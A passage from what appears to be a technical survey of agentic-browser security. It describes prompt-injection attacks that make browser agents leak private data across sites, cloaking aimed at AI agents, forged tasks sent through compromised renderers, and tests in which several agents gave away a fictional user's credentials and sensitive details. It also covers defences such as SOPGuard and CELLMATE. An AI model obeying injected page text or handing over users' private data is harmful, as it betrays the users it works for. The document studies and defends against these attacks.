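These 18 sites also distort the comparison with the older detectors. PhishIntention's precision was 1.0 on the 53 sites that every detector could load and 0.45 on all 71. The lower figure makes sense only if each of the six benign sites that PhishIntention couldn't load was counted as a false alarm, although Zhang and colleagues write that the older detectors effectively treated such sites as benign or non-existent. Those 53 sites are a fairer basis for comparison, and TraceScope's recall on them was still much higher, at 0.68 against 0.15 for PhishIntention.

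Some phishing sites use cloaking, which *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) describes as showing the phishing content only to visitors who meet certain criteria and showing everyone else a legitimate page or an error. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting malicious web addresses, distinguishes two forms. In server-side cloaking, the server decides what to show based on information such as the visitor's network address. In client-side cloaking, the page first reaches the browser and then checks for a human, for example with a pop-up or a puzzle.

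The code for this is often simple. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits (ready-made packages for setting up phishing pages) from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 600 blocked particular network addresses, while 284 made no attempt at evasion. Many of the blocked addresses belonged to Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud service or universities, where researchers might well run a sandbox. One kit rejected any visitor whose internet provider had "University" in its name, and another admitted only visitors from South Africa.

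*Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022) reports that 5–15% of phishing pages displayed a message such as "Page Not Found" while the server returned status 200, the code for success. Anyone comparing the video with the HAR would notice the mismatch. But a kit that Ousat and colleagues reproduce sends blocked visitors a real 404 status, so both records would show an ordinary missing page.

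Changing how a site is visited can greatly affect how well a detector works. Nakano and colleagues visited 32,487 suspicious addresses using browser settings, countries and network types that a language model chose based on earlier visits to similar sites. With one detector, recall rose from 62% for a headless browser in a US cloud to 95% for the adapted visitor. Because the detector stayed the same, this is more direct evidence of the visitor's effect than TraceScope's comparison. However, the share of harmless addresses wrongly flagged also fell, from 48% to 10%. Cloaking by phishing sites doesn't readily explain that drop, so some of the improvement may have had another cause.

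Attackers can also reverse cloaking and show the hostile page only to AI agents, as *A Whole New World* (2025) describes. A person who checked the same address would then see nothing wrong. The security company SPLX reports in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) that it built a site that served one page to regular browsers and another to Atlas, ChatGPT and Perplexity. Sites may still detect an agent whose browser looks like a person's, since Wang and colleagues could also tell agents from people by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

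### Interpreting a quiet run

In the two-week test, 39 of the 71 active sites produced no alarm, and 16 of those 39 were phishing. Some of the 16 may have hidden their attack from the sandbox. In others, the agent may have failed a puzzle or run out of time, or the judge may have missed the evidence. When a page withholds its content, investigators can examine its hosting instead. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that does this using past scans of the address and links to other malicious domains. Such evidence can expose a phishing site but doesn't show how an agent would have responded to the missing page.

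Anyone testing whether an agent resists attacks therefore has to check that the attack reached the model. If the injected text is in the saved page files but not in the harness's log of what it sent to the model, the harness left it out, perhaps because it was in a source-code comment. If the text is in neither record, the server may have withheld it or the site's owner may have removed it. In both cases the model never read the attack, so the run is not evidence that the model resisted it.

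When the tester doesn't know what the attack looks like, the best available check is to visit the address under several profiles at about the same time and compare the pages. This would be affordable at TraceScope's median cost of about $0.24 per address. Any difference would be a reason to investigate, though legitimate sites also vary their content by country and device. Even if all the pages were the same and harmless, the server might have identified every profile as a scanner.

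## Browser isolation and CELLMATE's rules on web requests

TraceScope's agent visits phishing pages under an invented identity, so no real account is at risk. An agent working for a real person may have several real accounts open in the same browser as an untrusted page. Two long-standing browser protections, the same-origin policy and site isolation, keep websites apart. Both still work when an agent uses the browser, but they restrict web pages and not the agent, which can read one site and type what it read into another.

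### How browsers keep sites apart

A page's origin is the combination of the scheme, host name and port in its address. For a page w,

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w)).

Two pages have the same origin only if their scheme, host and port all match. The encrypted (HTTPS) and unencrypted (HTTP) versions of a page therefore have different origins. A shop's checkout and help pages also have different origins if the help pages are on a separate subdomain.

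The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, stops a script on one origin's page from reading or changing another origin's data. If a user has a bank open in one tab and a hostile page in the next, the hostile page's script can't read the balance. The policy also applies when one page embeds another in an iframe, as websites often do with advertisements. It doesn't restrict the user, who can copy an account number from the bank and paste it anywhere.

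Site isolation adds a second barrier in case a bug lets a hostile page get past the first. Chrome has one privileged browser process, which handles files, networking and the interface, and many renderer processes, which run page code and draw the pages. Different sites get different renderers. An attacker who takes over one renderer gets that site's data but normally needs a second bug to reach anything else. Chrome introduced site isolation in 2018. The change mitigated 94 bugs reported over the preceding four years and used 9–13% more memory, according to figures cited in *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026).

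### The crossing that the browser doesn't record

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a delivery date in their email and then post a question on the shop's forum. The email's text is still in the model's context when the agent types in the forum's comment box. The browser permits both the page read and the keystrokes, and the same-origin check never runs because no script on the forum requests the email's data. If the comment includes the user's home address, the network log shows the address going to the forum but not where the agent got it.

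The trajectory is more useful because it contains both the email and the comment. An investigator can search the comment for strings from the email, though a simple search would miss a summary or translation. Even an exact match may not have come from the email if the address also appears in the user's request or on the shop's own page.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, 2026) measured how often data crosses this way in agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent. In each run, the agent first handled private information on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then did an ordinary task on a second page that contained an injected instruction to disclose the information. They counted a run as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page.

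ChatGPT Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs on synthetic pages, including 29 of the 30 runs where the second page was a form the attacker owned. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, did so in 3% to 100% of runs with GPT-5.4, depending on the pair of sites.

When the researchers removed the injected text, they saw no crossings between pages that the agent visited one after the other. They then had BrowserOS work on a page that embedded the private page in an iframe, and asked it, for example, to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. Private data crossed in every run, with no attacker involved. This was to be expected, since the request covered the embedded page too, but it means that a crossing alone isn't evidence of an attack.

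### Which agents read across origins

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built small websites, some with embedded pages from another origin, and asked each agent about the content. Four agents used the embedded page: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. All four could also type into pages when the user asked.

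Those two abilities are enough for data theft if an injection succeeds. A hostile page can tell the agent to include the embedded page in its summary and to enter the summary in a form. The researchers demonstrated this on Atlas with the hostile page outside the frame and with it inside. The second case is more worrying because a hostile advertisement may well sit inside a page where the user is logged in. A hostile outer page has little to steal, since sites often refuse to load private pages inside other websites.

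For the other three agents, the researchers found the conditions for the attack but no working injection. The evidence on Atlas is also limited, because the test of whether agents follow page text used a user prompt that told the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete injection attack, and Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington. The demonstration shows that Atlas's architecture didn't stop the data once the model tried to move it. The 99 crossings in 150 runs help to estimate how easily a page can get the model to try, which the demonstration doesn't measure.

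Brave's Leo, Copilot in Microsoft Edge and Firefox's AI Mode did not use embedded pages, even from the same origin. In Firefox, users can see why in the chat, because the prompt that the "Summarize page" button writes there contains only the outer page's text. With most of the other products, the researchers could see only what the agent did, so they couldn't always tell whether the software withheld the content or the model received it but didn't use it. The difference matters because a better-written injection may get a model to use text it would otherwise have ignored, but not text it never received.

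An agent's saved memory can also carry data between sites long after a visit. The researchers' test pages mentioned different animals that a fictional Alice liked. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list seven of them, citing past conversations and pages. If a hostile page puts a false bank telephone number into that memory, the agent might repeat it weeks later, when the session's record no longer includes that page.

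### Routes in and out of the conversation

Trail of Bits, a security company, tested several agentic browsers. It doesn't name them because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. Its report, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, divides the system into four trust zones: the chat context, third-party servers such as the model provider's, the websites a user visits, and the wider internet. It classifies attacks by how data moves between zones.

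| Movement of data | What happened in a test |
|---|---|
| From the internet into the chat | A document made the agent repeat a false historical claim |
| From a logged-in website into the chat | The agent opened another site and read the user's name |
| From the chat into a website | The agent logged the user into an account that the attacker controlled |
| From the chat to the internet | The agent opened an address that contained data from the conversation |

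An attacker can combine these movements. An injected instruction comes in from the internet, the agent fetches private data from a logged-in site, and the data leaves in a request. Restricting the sites an agent may contact did not reliably prevent the last step, because the testers got data out through ordinary search queries and the name lookups a browser makes before it connects.

The forced login is harder to spot because the injection doesn't have to send any of the user's data anywhere. The user might later type something private into what they believe is their own account, so a log of the agent's run could end before any harm occurs. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its tests show that these routes exist but not how often they work.

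Attackers can also hijack an agent without manipulating its model. Lee and colleagues, led from the South Korean university KAIST, assumed that a hostile page had already used a memory bug to take over its own renderer. Site isolation is meant to contain the damage from such an attack, but agentic browsers keep a message channel open between each renderer and the background process that runs the agent, because the agent needs page content. The researchers used this channel to send a forged message posing as a new task from the user, and the background process accepted it without checking the sender.

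The tests covered two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions. Forged tasks worked on all of them except WebPilot, which only reads and summarises pages and so had nothing worth triggering. A second attack over the same kind of channel retrieved stored information from all nine, such as chat histories or keys for paid access to a model.

The study used an older version of Chromium with two known bugs, and a fully updated browser would have stopped its particular exploit. The assumption is still realistic, because Lee and colleagues count an average of at least one published Chrome flaw every two months that lets an attacker run code in a renderer. Trail of Bits says many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches.

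A forged task would mislead an investigator because it arrives as a user's request. The harness would probably log it as one, and the trajectory would then look like a model doing what its user asked. The privileged browser process attaches the sender's origin to every message, and a compromised renderer can't change that label. Lee and colleagues recommend rejecting tasks that don't come from the agent's own panel. Logging the sender's origin would also let an investigator find forgeries afterwards.

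BrowserOS changed its design after receiving the report and began taking prompts through a small server on the user's machine. The researchers found that a hostile page could send forged prompts to this server as web requests, without exploiting a browser bug.

### Chrome's origin sets

Google limits which origins an agent in Chrome can use during a task. Parker describes two lists of origins, read-only ones that the agent may read and read-writable ones where it may also click and type. If an iframe's origin is on neither list, Chrome doesn't show its content to the model. A separate gating function, which never sees untrusted page content, decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task. Chrome also permits addresses the model writes only if they are known and public, because a made-up address could carry private data.

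In the earlier example, the email site would be read-only and the shop read-writable. A hostile review on the shop could not send the agent to the user's bank. But the home address could still go from the email to the forum, because the design lets data from any readable origin pass to any writable one. The lists restrict which sites can receive data, but they don't record the source of each piece of text.

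Parker also says that the first version tracks only the read-writable list. This is consistent with the Washington result from the following weeks, in which Chrome's agent still read embedded pages from other origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision would withstand malicious input.

Google also uses a User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action without seeing the page. Google hasn't published results for it, but Lee and colleagues tested a related design on BrowserOS and the extension Nanobrowser. They kept page content out of the planning step and had another model compare each action with the user's request. This defence reduced the success rate of injections from 89% to zero on BrowserOS and from 52% to zero on Nanobrowser. However, each attack only tried to make the agent visit another address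 once. BrowserOS also completed fewer ordinary tasks with the defence, 14% instead of 20%.

### Labelling text with its origin

Recording the crossing itself would require a label that follows text through the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues built SOPGuard, which adds such labels in BrowserOS. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin. When the model writes something new, SOPGuard prompts it to list the stored items it used, and labels the new text with all of their origins. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any differ, it stops and prompts the user.

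SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero in the researchers' tests and made tasks 2.07–5.79% slower. A zero rate means that no data crossed without a person's approval, but a person can approve a transfer by mistake. The labels would also give an investigator the link that the trajectory lacks. That link is weaker evidence than a recorded event because it comes from the model's own attribution of its sources, although attributions by GPT-5.4 and o3 closely matched human annotations, scoring at least 0.955 where 1 is a perfect match.

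Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that doesn't require querying the model. The browser lists every origin that has contributed to a conversation. If the list contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin, and if it contains more, the agent may send none. This rule is easy to enforce and to check from a log, but it would prevent the agent from posting on the forum after reading the email. Wang and colleagues tried a comparable approach, labelling new text with every origin in the history, and found it so inaccurate that users would face many needless warnings.

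### From a click to a request

All of these defences apply to whole sites and do little to limit what an agent may do on a site it is allowed to use. An agent with permission to order a kettle could also change the delivery address or delete the account. Meng, Feng and colleagues released *CELLMATE* in December 2025 and have since revised it. The paper proposes limiting individual actions with a Chrome extension that checks web requests against rules chosen for the task.

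It is hard to place rules directly on an agent's actions because the same action can have different effects. A click at coordinates (246, 1023) may open an email on one screen and delete it on another. Meng and colleagues call this the semantic gap. People think of rules such as "don't delete my email", but the software has to enforce them on clicks and keystrokes.

Blocking one of the agent's tools doesn't solve the problem. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

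A web request is more informative because the website's server has to be able to interpret it. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, a POST request (the usual kind for submitting data) to the address for SSH keys adds a login key to the user's account. The request does the same thing regardless of which button the agent pressed or where it was on the screen. If an advertisement moves under the cursor just before the click, the extension still checks the request that results.

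An interception proxy works on the same traffic, but most addresses are harder to interpret than GitLab's. CELLMATE therefore needs an agent sitemap, a file that names and describes a website's security-relevant requests. Meng and colleagues expect websites to write and host these files. They wrote GitLab's by hand, covering 51 operations. For this they used the site's open-source code, which already connects each address to the function that handles it.

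### A rule for a shop

Suppose that a user has put a kettle in an Amazon cart and asks an agent to check out if the total is no more than $50. The kettle costs $42 and delivery $6.50. Meng and colleagues' example rule for Amazon would work as follows:

| Part | Who supplies it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Sitemap entry | The shop | A POST request to the order address means PlaceOrder, and the checkout page displays totalAmount |
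| Rule | The shop or another trusted party | Allow PlaceOrder only if totalAmount ≤ maxAmount |
| Limit | A language model, from the user's request | maxAmount = 50 |
| Check | The extension, when the browser tries to send the order | 48.50 ≤ 50, so the order goes through |

For this task, CELLMATE would also permit ViewCart but not UpdateCart. If a hostile review leads the agent to try to add a second kettle, the extension blocks the request to change the cart. If the total rises above $50 for some other reason, the extension blocks the order.

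The order request doesn't include the total, and the browser discards the checkout page before sending the request, so the extension has to copy the total from that page and store it. The copy can be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page updates, so the prototype slows down actions that follow each other too quickly. A price limit alone would allow two orders of $49 each, but CELLMATE can also count matching requests and allow only one.

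The check still depends on the total displayed on the checkout page, which the extension's script sends to the background process over a channel like the one Lee and colleagues abused. An attacker who had taken over the renderer for the shop's own page could send a false total. Site isolation makes this difficult for an attacker on another site, and Meng and colleagues exclude the case by assuming the browser is trustworthy.

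### Choosing rules from the user's request

CELLMATE uses a language model to choose the rules. The model first identifies the websites involved from the user's request. Then, for each website, it receives descriptions of the available rules and selects the smallest set that would let the agent finish the task. It also fills in values such as the $50 limit. The user can correct the selection before confirming it, and the rules then stay fixed unless the user changes them. This model never receives web page content, so text injected into a page can't cause it to grant the agent more access.

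Meng and colleagues tested the second step on 209 tasks for shops, travel sites and software-development sites. Three models chose exactly the right rules in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of site. They got both the rules and the values right in 81% to 97% of the 32 shopping tasks that also required values. Some errors blocked a necessary action, while others gave the agent more power than it needed. In one case, a user wanted to add a sofa to a wishlist, but the model selected a rule for adding it to the shopping cart.

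These scores apply to carefully worded requests. The researchers rewrote tasks from an existing benchmark so that they named the website naturally and included limits such as a maximum price. CELLMATE is designed to reject a request like "buy a kettle" because it doesn't name a website, but people often phrase requests this way. The confirmation step may not catch many mistakes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to earlier research in which users didn't reliably notice or act on security warnings.

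### The GitLab test

Meng and colleagues tested enforcement on part of WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks against web agents. In their own trials, the benchmark's injected text succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. They didn't rely on that text to test enforcement, because most of those attacks would have failed anyway, which would have made a defence look good.

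Researchers tested CELLMATE with 12 browser scripts that directly carried out WASP's attacker goals for GitLab, as a completely hijacked agent might. The goals included deleting a project, adding an attacker's login key and stealing access tokens. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue (a report of a problem in a project) and to upvote one. CELLMATE selected the correct rules for both tasks and blocked all 12 attacks.

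This is a good test of whether the extension enforces its rules, since the result doesn't depend on whether a model resists the attack. It is much weaker evidence about attacks in general, because all 12 goals required actions that the rules already forbade. WASP's remaining scenarios, on a copy of Reddit, mostly involve phishing or harassment in comments, and the researchers left them out because commenting is a legitimate action. They also didn't measure how often a real agent could still complete its work under the rules across a wide range of sites.

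CELLMATE added a modest delay. Eleven page navigations on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with 100 sitemap entries (7.25% longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). That is about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds more per navigation. In real use, the model's response time would make up most of the wait. The test didn't include the time needed to choose the rules at the start.

### Harm without a forbidden request

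CELLMATE rests on the premise that any action with side effects eventually sends a request to the website's server. This is generally true of ordering, posting, deleting and changing account settings, because the server must receive a request before it can carry it out. Once a page has loaded, however, the agent can read all of it without sending the site another request. CELLMATE can stop the page from loading, but it can't control what the agent retains from it. If the harness runs outside the browser, the page text also goes to the model's provider over a connection that a browser extension doesn't handle.

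In the email example, the rules would have to permit both reading the message and posting on the forum. The agent could then put the user's home address in its question, and CELLMATE would let it through as an allowed comment. Meng and colleagues say they don't track whether data from one page influenced a later request. A system like SOPGuard could add that check, although it would depend on the model's own report of its sources.

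Actions on the user's own computer are another gap. CELLMATE assumes that the agent can't open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools, and suggests that companies enforce this through Chrome's administrative policies. But Trail of Bits found agentic browsers that let the agent add pages to the user's browsing history, so an attacker could fill it with illegal sites. Adding a history entry doesn't inherently require a request to any website. The same is true of the forged messages in the KAIST study, which travel between processes inside the browser.

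Harmful values inside permitted requests are the hardest to catch. The Amazon rule checks the price but not the product or the delivery address, so a $45 order sent to a stranger would pass. A website could add rules for both, but someone has to anticipate each value that matters and find a reliable place to read it. In a comment or an email, the harm may lie in the meaning of the text, which a numeric comparison can't detect.

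*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines two actions whose effects can depend heavily on one value. In the first, an agent given a read-only task reaches another website and approves a request for access to an account. CELLMATE would block this by default if that site wasn't part of the task. In the second, the agent registers a webhook, which makes a service automatically send future notifications to an address the user never mentioned. If CELLMATE's rules allow registering webhooks, they also need a condition on the address. The service then sends its data directly to that address, so the browser has no later request to record or block.

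Page scripts also complicate the premise, because they can cause requests too. CELLMATE's check does not depend on whether the agent or a script caused a request, which is an advantage for prevention. The kettle visit included two form submissions to an unknown host. CELLMATE's default rule would have blocked both unless the shop had listed that host as trusted, and nobody would have had to work out which one followed from the agent's click.

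CELLMATE's rules apply to a request regardless of what sent it, which makes blocked requests harder to attribute. Counting them all as failed attacks would overstate the danger, because some would come from ordinary advertising scripts. The sitemap would help investigators somewhat, since a log entry such as "PlaceOrder, total $48.50" is much easier to match to a model's message than a raw address.

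Many websites also use WebSockets, connections that stay open so that scripts on the page can exchange messages with the server at any time, without a separate web request for each action. These messages often have a format specific to the application, and CELLMATE doesn't check them. If a website saves changes over such a connection, it could receive an agent's edits without CELLMATE applying any rule. Mistakes in a sitemap have a similar effect. Meng and colleagues say that if a website leaves out or misdescribes a request, protection falls back to whatever the browser and the model already provide.

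## What the visited website can record about an agent

CELLMATE checks a request before it leaves the user's browser. The website receives that request, but not the user's prompt, the model's messages or the harness's log. To learn more about visitors, the site's operator can keep more of the technical detail sent with each visit and add scripts that report what happens on its pages.

### What arrives with a visit

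A website can record the network address of an agent that visits it. It can also record the Client Hello, the unencrypted message a browser sends to start the TLS handshake, in which the browser and server agree on how to encrypt the connection. The Client Hello lists the encryption methods and extensions the browser supports. Different programs send different lists, and a method called JA4 turns each list into a short code that sites can compare. After the handshake, the site can record the request's headers, the data collected by scripts on the page, and any forms the agent submits.

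| What the site records | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The network, such as a university or a data centre | Who or what is using the connection |
| Handshake pattern | The software that opened the connection | Whether a person or a model operates it |
| Headers | The browser version and language that the visitor claims | Whether the claims are true |
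| Browser properties, read by a script | Screen size, fonts, processor cores, permission settings | Whether they are typical of the agent or only of the machine |
| Mouse, keyboard and scroll events, read by a script | How the visitor operates the page | Why the visitor took each action |
| Submitted form data | Whatever the visitor entered | Where an agent got it |

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six browser agents and several conventional automation tools to their own test sites, and also visited the sites by hand. They then trained a classifier to identify, from technical signals, whether each of 1,370 visits came from a human or from a particular tool. It was right 45% of the time using the handshake alone, 60% using the address alone and 81% using both. Its accuracy was 93% with browser properties and headers, and 99%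 with all the signals together.

A website can learn little from the handshake about an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Claude for Chrome runs in an ordinary Chrome browser, so it opens connections as Chrome does. ChatGPT Agent runs in the cloud, and its handshake matched that of no other tool in the study. It also always reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels. The 99% figure comes from a very small sample of computers, however. All the human visits came from two of the researchers' laptops, which also ran the local agents, so the classifier was never tested on visits from other users' computers.

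A website can recognise a simple script more easily than an agent that drives a real browser. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) treats a missing Accept-Language header as a strong sign of automation, because browsers normally send this header to state the user's preferred language. The agent's browser would normally send it too.

### Eight agents in a shoe shop

A site can also learn about an agent by giving it something to respond to. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to examine eight products, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Project Mariner. The researchers read documentation and source code where they could, used public test sites that check a browser's security features, and built a small online shoe shop to test the agents' decisions.

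The shop's main page linked to two pages on other domains, one for sneakers and one for dress shoes. The researchers sent each agent to the main page and asked it to find the lowest price for shoes. Since the user never mentioned the other two domains, the agent had no reason to assume the user trusted them. The sneaker page was the control, an ordinary listing. The dress-shoe page added whatever the researchers wanted to test, such as a cookie banner or a form asking for an email address.

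The control page shows whether an agent can use the shop at all. Amazon's Nova Act didn't click any links until the researchers told it to click "view details" for each shoe.

Ukani and colleagues counted a privacy risk only if a user would not have faced it in the browser the agent was built on. They compared agents built on Chromium with ordinary Chrome. They found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least two in every product.

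| Area | Vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's components | 8 | Director, from the company Browserbase, used a browser 16 major versions out of date |
| Protection against unsafe sites | 8 | Six products gave no warning about a known phishing address |
| Tracking across sites | 3 | Director kept data such as cookies between sessions, without telling users or letting them delete it |
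| Cookie banners and permission requests | 5 | Four products accepted all cookies in at least one test |
| Personal information | 6 | Director entered the user's credit card number in a shop's form |

Thirteen of the 30 problems come from just two findings, each counted once per product. Seven products work only with a model on someone else's servers, and six showed no phishing warning. Chrome normally warns users about addresses on Google's Safe Browsing list, so the researchers tested each product with a harmless page from that list. Only Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's desktop-control set-up, kept their browsers' warnings. Perplexity fixed the problem in Comet after the researchers reported it, but OpenAI dismissed the report.

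To test how agents handled personal information, the researchers invented a user called Sarah, with an email address, a ZIP code in Madison, Wisconsin, and a password. One version of the dress-shoe page showed the price and had a form offering a discount in exchange for personal details. In the other version, the server sent the price only after the visitor filled in the form.

Director and Claude Computer Use gave away Sarah's email address, postcode and login details in both versions. In further tests they also gave her age, gender, race and sexual orientation. Claude for Chrome gave only her age and postcode, and only when the page withheld the price. Most of the other agents entered placeholders such as "test@example.com" or reported that they couldn't get the price.

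Sarah had told the agents that she used the same username and password for most sites, which an agent might take as permission to log in. Two of the agents also told a shoe shop her sexual orientation, even though the price was already on the page, and what she said about her login doesn't explain that disclosure.

### Conclusions about a closed product

These tests work on closed products, without access to the software or the model's reasoning, because the researchers control what goes in and receive what comes out. They chose details that a model was unlikely to guess, so Sarah's postcode appearing in a form would probably not be a coincidence. They also put her details in different places an agent might look, including its personalisation settings, a connected email account, an earlier chat message and the browser's saved form data. As a control, they ran the test without giving the agent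 any details. The three agents that disclosed Sarah's details had received them in an earlier message.

A website can record what an agent does, but it's harder to find out which part of the product was responsible. Browser Use accepted cookies on every version of the page when it ran in Chromium, because it loaded a browser extension that accepts them automatically. In Chrome, it accepted them only when the page demanded a choice before showing the price. Browser Use is open-source, so anyone can check which extensions it loads, but in a closed product the same result could easily be mistaken for the model's decision.

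A page with a self-signed certificate, which browsers normally warn about, produced a similar ambiguity. Director opened the page without any warning. Browser Use displayed the warning, but its model, a version of Claude, clicked through it. Both visits would leave a request for the page in the server's web log, and the site could not tell from that request alone whether the browser had shown a warning.

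The findings also apply only to the versions tested. Director's browser was out of date in September 2025, but Browserbase had updated it by mid-November.

### FP-Agent: how agents type, scroll and click

In the FP-Agent study, Wang and colleagues tested whether a site could tell agents from people and from one another. They gave every visitor a separate copy of their test site at a random address and rejected all other requests, so they knew who had produced each record. Seven agents each made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates contributed another 546 visits on their own computers.

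A script on the site collected 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the visits and tested them on the rest. They report F₁, which combines precision and recall:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A score of 1 means no errors. In a second experiment, they trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third.

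| Features used | F₁ on tasks seen in training | F₁ on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93–0.97 |

The browser features often reflected the computer more than the agent. Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use all produced the same features on the researchers' Mac. Every Atlas visit came from that Mac, but only some of the other two agents' visits did, so the classifier attributed all visits with those features to Atlas.

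The agents' behaviour was much more distinctive. People left a continuous trail of mouse movements, while all seven agents made the pointer jump straight to whatever they clicked. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet pasted text into fields. Manus, from Meta, pressed keys about 1.4 milliseconds apart, far faster and more regularly than any student. Claude usually filled in fields without pressing keys, but it typed when the forum task asked it to. The user's prompt can therefore change the behaviour a site is trying to recognise, a problem that *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also raises.

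The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The test set contained only about 109 human visits. Even if those visits were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 human visitors a day would mistake almost 3,000 of them for agents. The visits weren't independent, because each student made several, and the researchers don't mention keeping each student's visits together when they divided the data into training and test sets. They also acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample. Other people may use phones, which don't leave a mouse trail, or password managers, which fill in fields without typing.

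A real site relying on behaviour alone could probably expect results closer to those for new tasks. Adding browser features helped a lot, but the same computers appeared in training and testing, so some of that benefit might disappear with unfamiliar machines. The classifier needed about a minute of activity before the combined score levelled off. Visitors can imitate all of these signals, so human-looking behaviour doesn't prove that a visitor is human.

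### Automated, which product, which model

An online shop that notices an unusual visit may want to know whether the visitor was automated, which agent product was used, and which model generated the clicks. Each answer requires more evidence than the one before.

A jumping pointer and text that appears without keystrokes are good evidence of automation, but they don't establish that a language model was involved, because conventional scripts can operate a browser the same way. FP-Agent's data included only agents and people, so its scores don't show how well it would separate agents from scripts.

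A website can identify which agent product is visiting only if it has a list of known products and a feature that distinguishes them. FP-Agent assigns every visit to one of seven agents or to "human", so it would mislabel an eighth agent. Updates can also make the list obsolete. For example, ChatGPT Agent's browser features changed during the study.

A website could easily record one agent as two unrelated visitors, because an agent's requests can come from both its provider's servers and the user's computer. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, the controls blocked some requests labelled ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, which came from the providers' servers. Claude for Chrome and Comet continued their tasks on the researchers' computers.

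The features that identify an agent product may reveal nothing about the model it runs. Skyvern, an open-source agent, enters most of a long text at once and then types the last 20 characters 10 milliseconds apart. Skyvern's source code sets this pattern, so it would be the same for any model that enters text through Skyvern.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website can identify the model behind an agent, using 14 models in the same harness on Wikipedia and Amazon. A classifier that used only page events identified the models with an average F₁ of about 0.75, compared with roughly 0.07 for guessing. The most useful clues were about timing, such as how long a model waited before acting and how much its pauses varied.

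Identification failed when the harness changed. In a test with six models, a classifier trained on one harness and tested on another scored 0.10 to 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy. A site therefore needs examples of each model in the harness it is likely to meet, and misidentifying the product can lead it to misidentify the model. Moving from one website to the other also reduced F₁ for the 14 models to between 0.26 and 0.30.

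The classifier also needed a long visit. Its average F₁ was 0.27 after 10 events and 0.72 after 100, so a visit in which an agent opens a product page and clicks one button would provide very little evidence. When a model was missing from the training data, the classifier was usually only somewhat better than chance at recognising it as unfamiliar.

If a site is right 99% of the time about whether a visitor is automated, 90% of the time about which product it is when the first answer is right, and 75% of the time about which model it uses when the first two are right, all three answers will be right only about 67% of the time. Even when they are all right, the site has identified a model only for the session as a whole. If the agent uses one model to plan and another to approve actions, this doesn't establish which of them was responsible for a particular click.

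### What a signature would add

Agents could also identify themselves with cryptographic signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft of Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for doing this. An agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address it controls. The agent signs part of each request with the matching private key and includes the public key's address. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and can then log the address as the visitor's identity.

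A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered part of the request. If the address belongs to OpenAI, the signature is much better evidence of the provider than screen size or typing patterns. The site can also recognise the provider on later visits, even after the provider replaces its key. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent already sends signature headers.

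The signature doesn't identify the user or establish who operates the agent, which is often what matters after an intrusion. It also doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised its action. The draft doesn't require the agent to name its model, although a provider could add a signed header that names it. Signing is voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't sign their requests, so an unsigned request isn't evidence of a human visitor.

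How much a signature proves about an action depends on what it covers. At a minimum, it covers the website's host name, the address of the key, and the times when the signature starts and expires. Meunier and Major warn that such a signature remains valid for any page or form on that host until it expires, and recommend a limit of 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a digest of the form's contents, but their draft doesn't require either.

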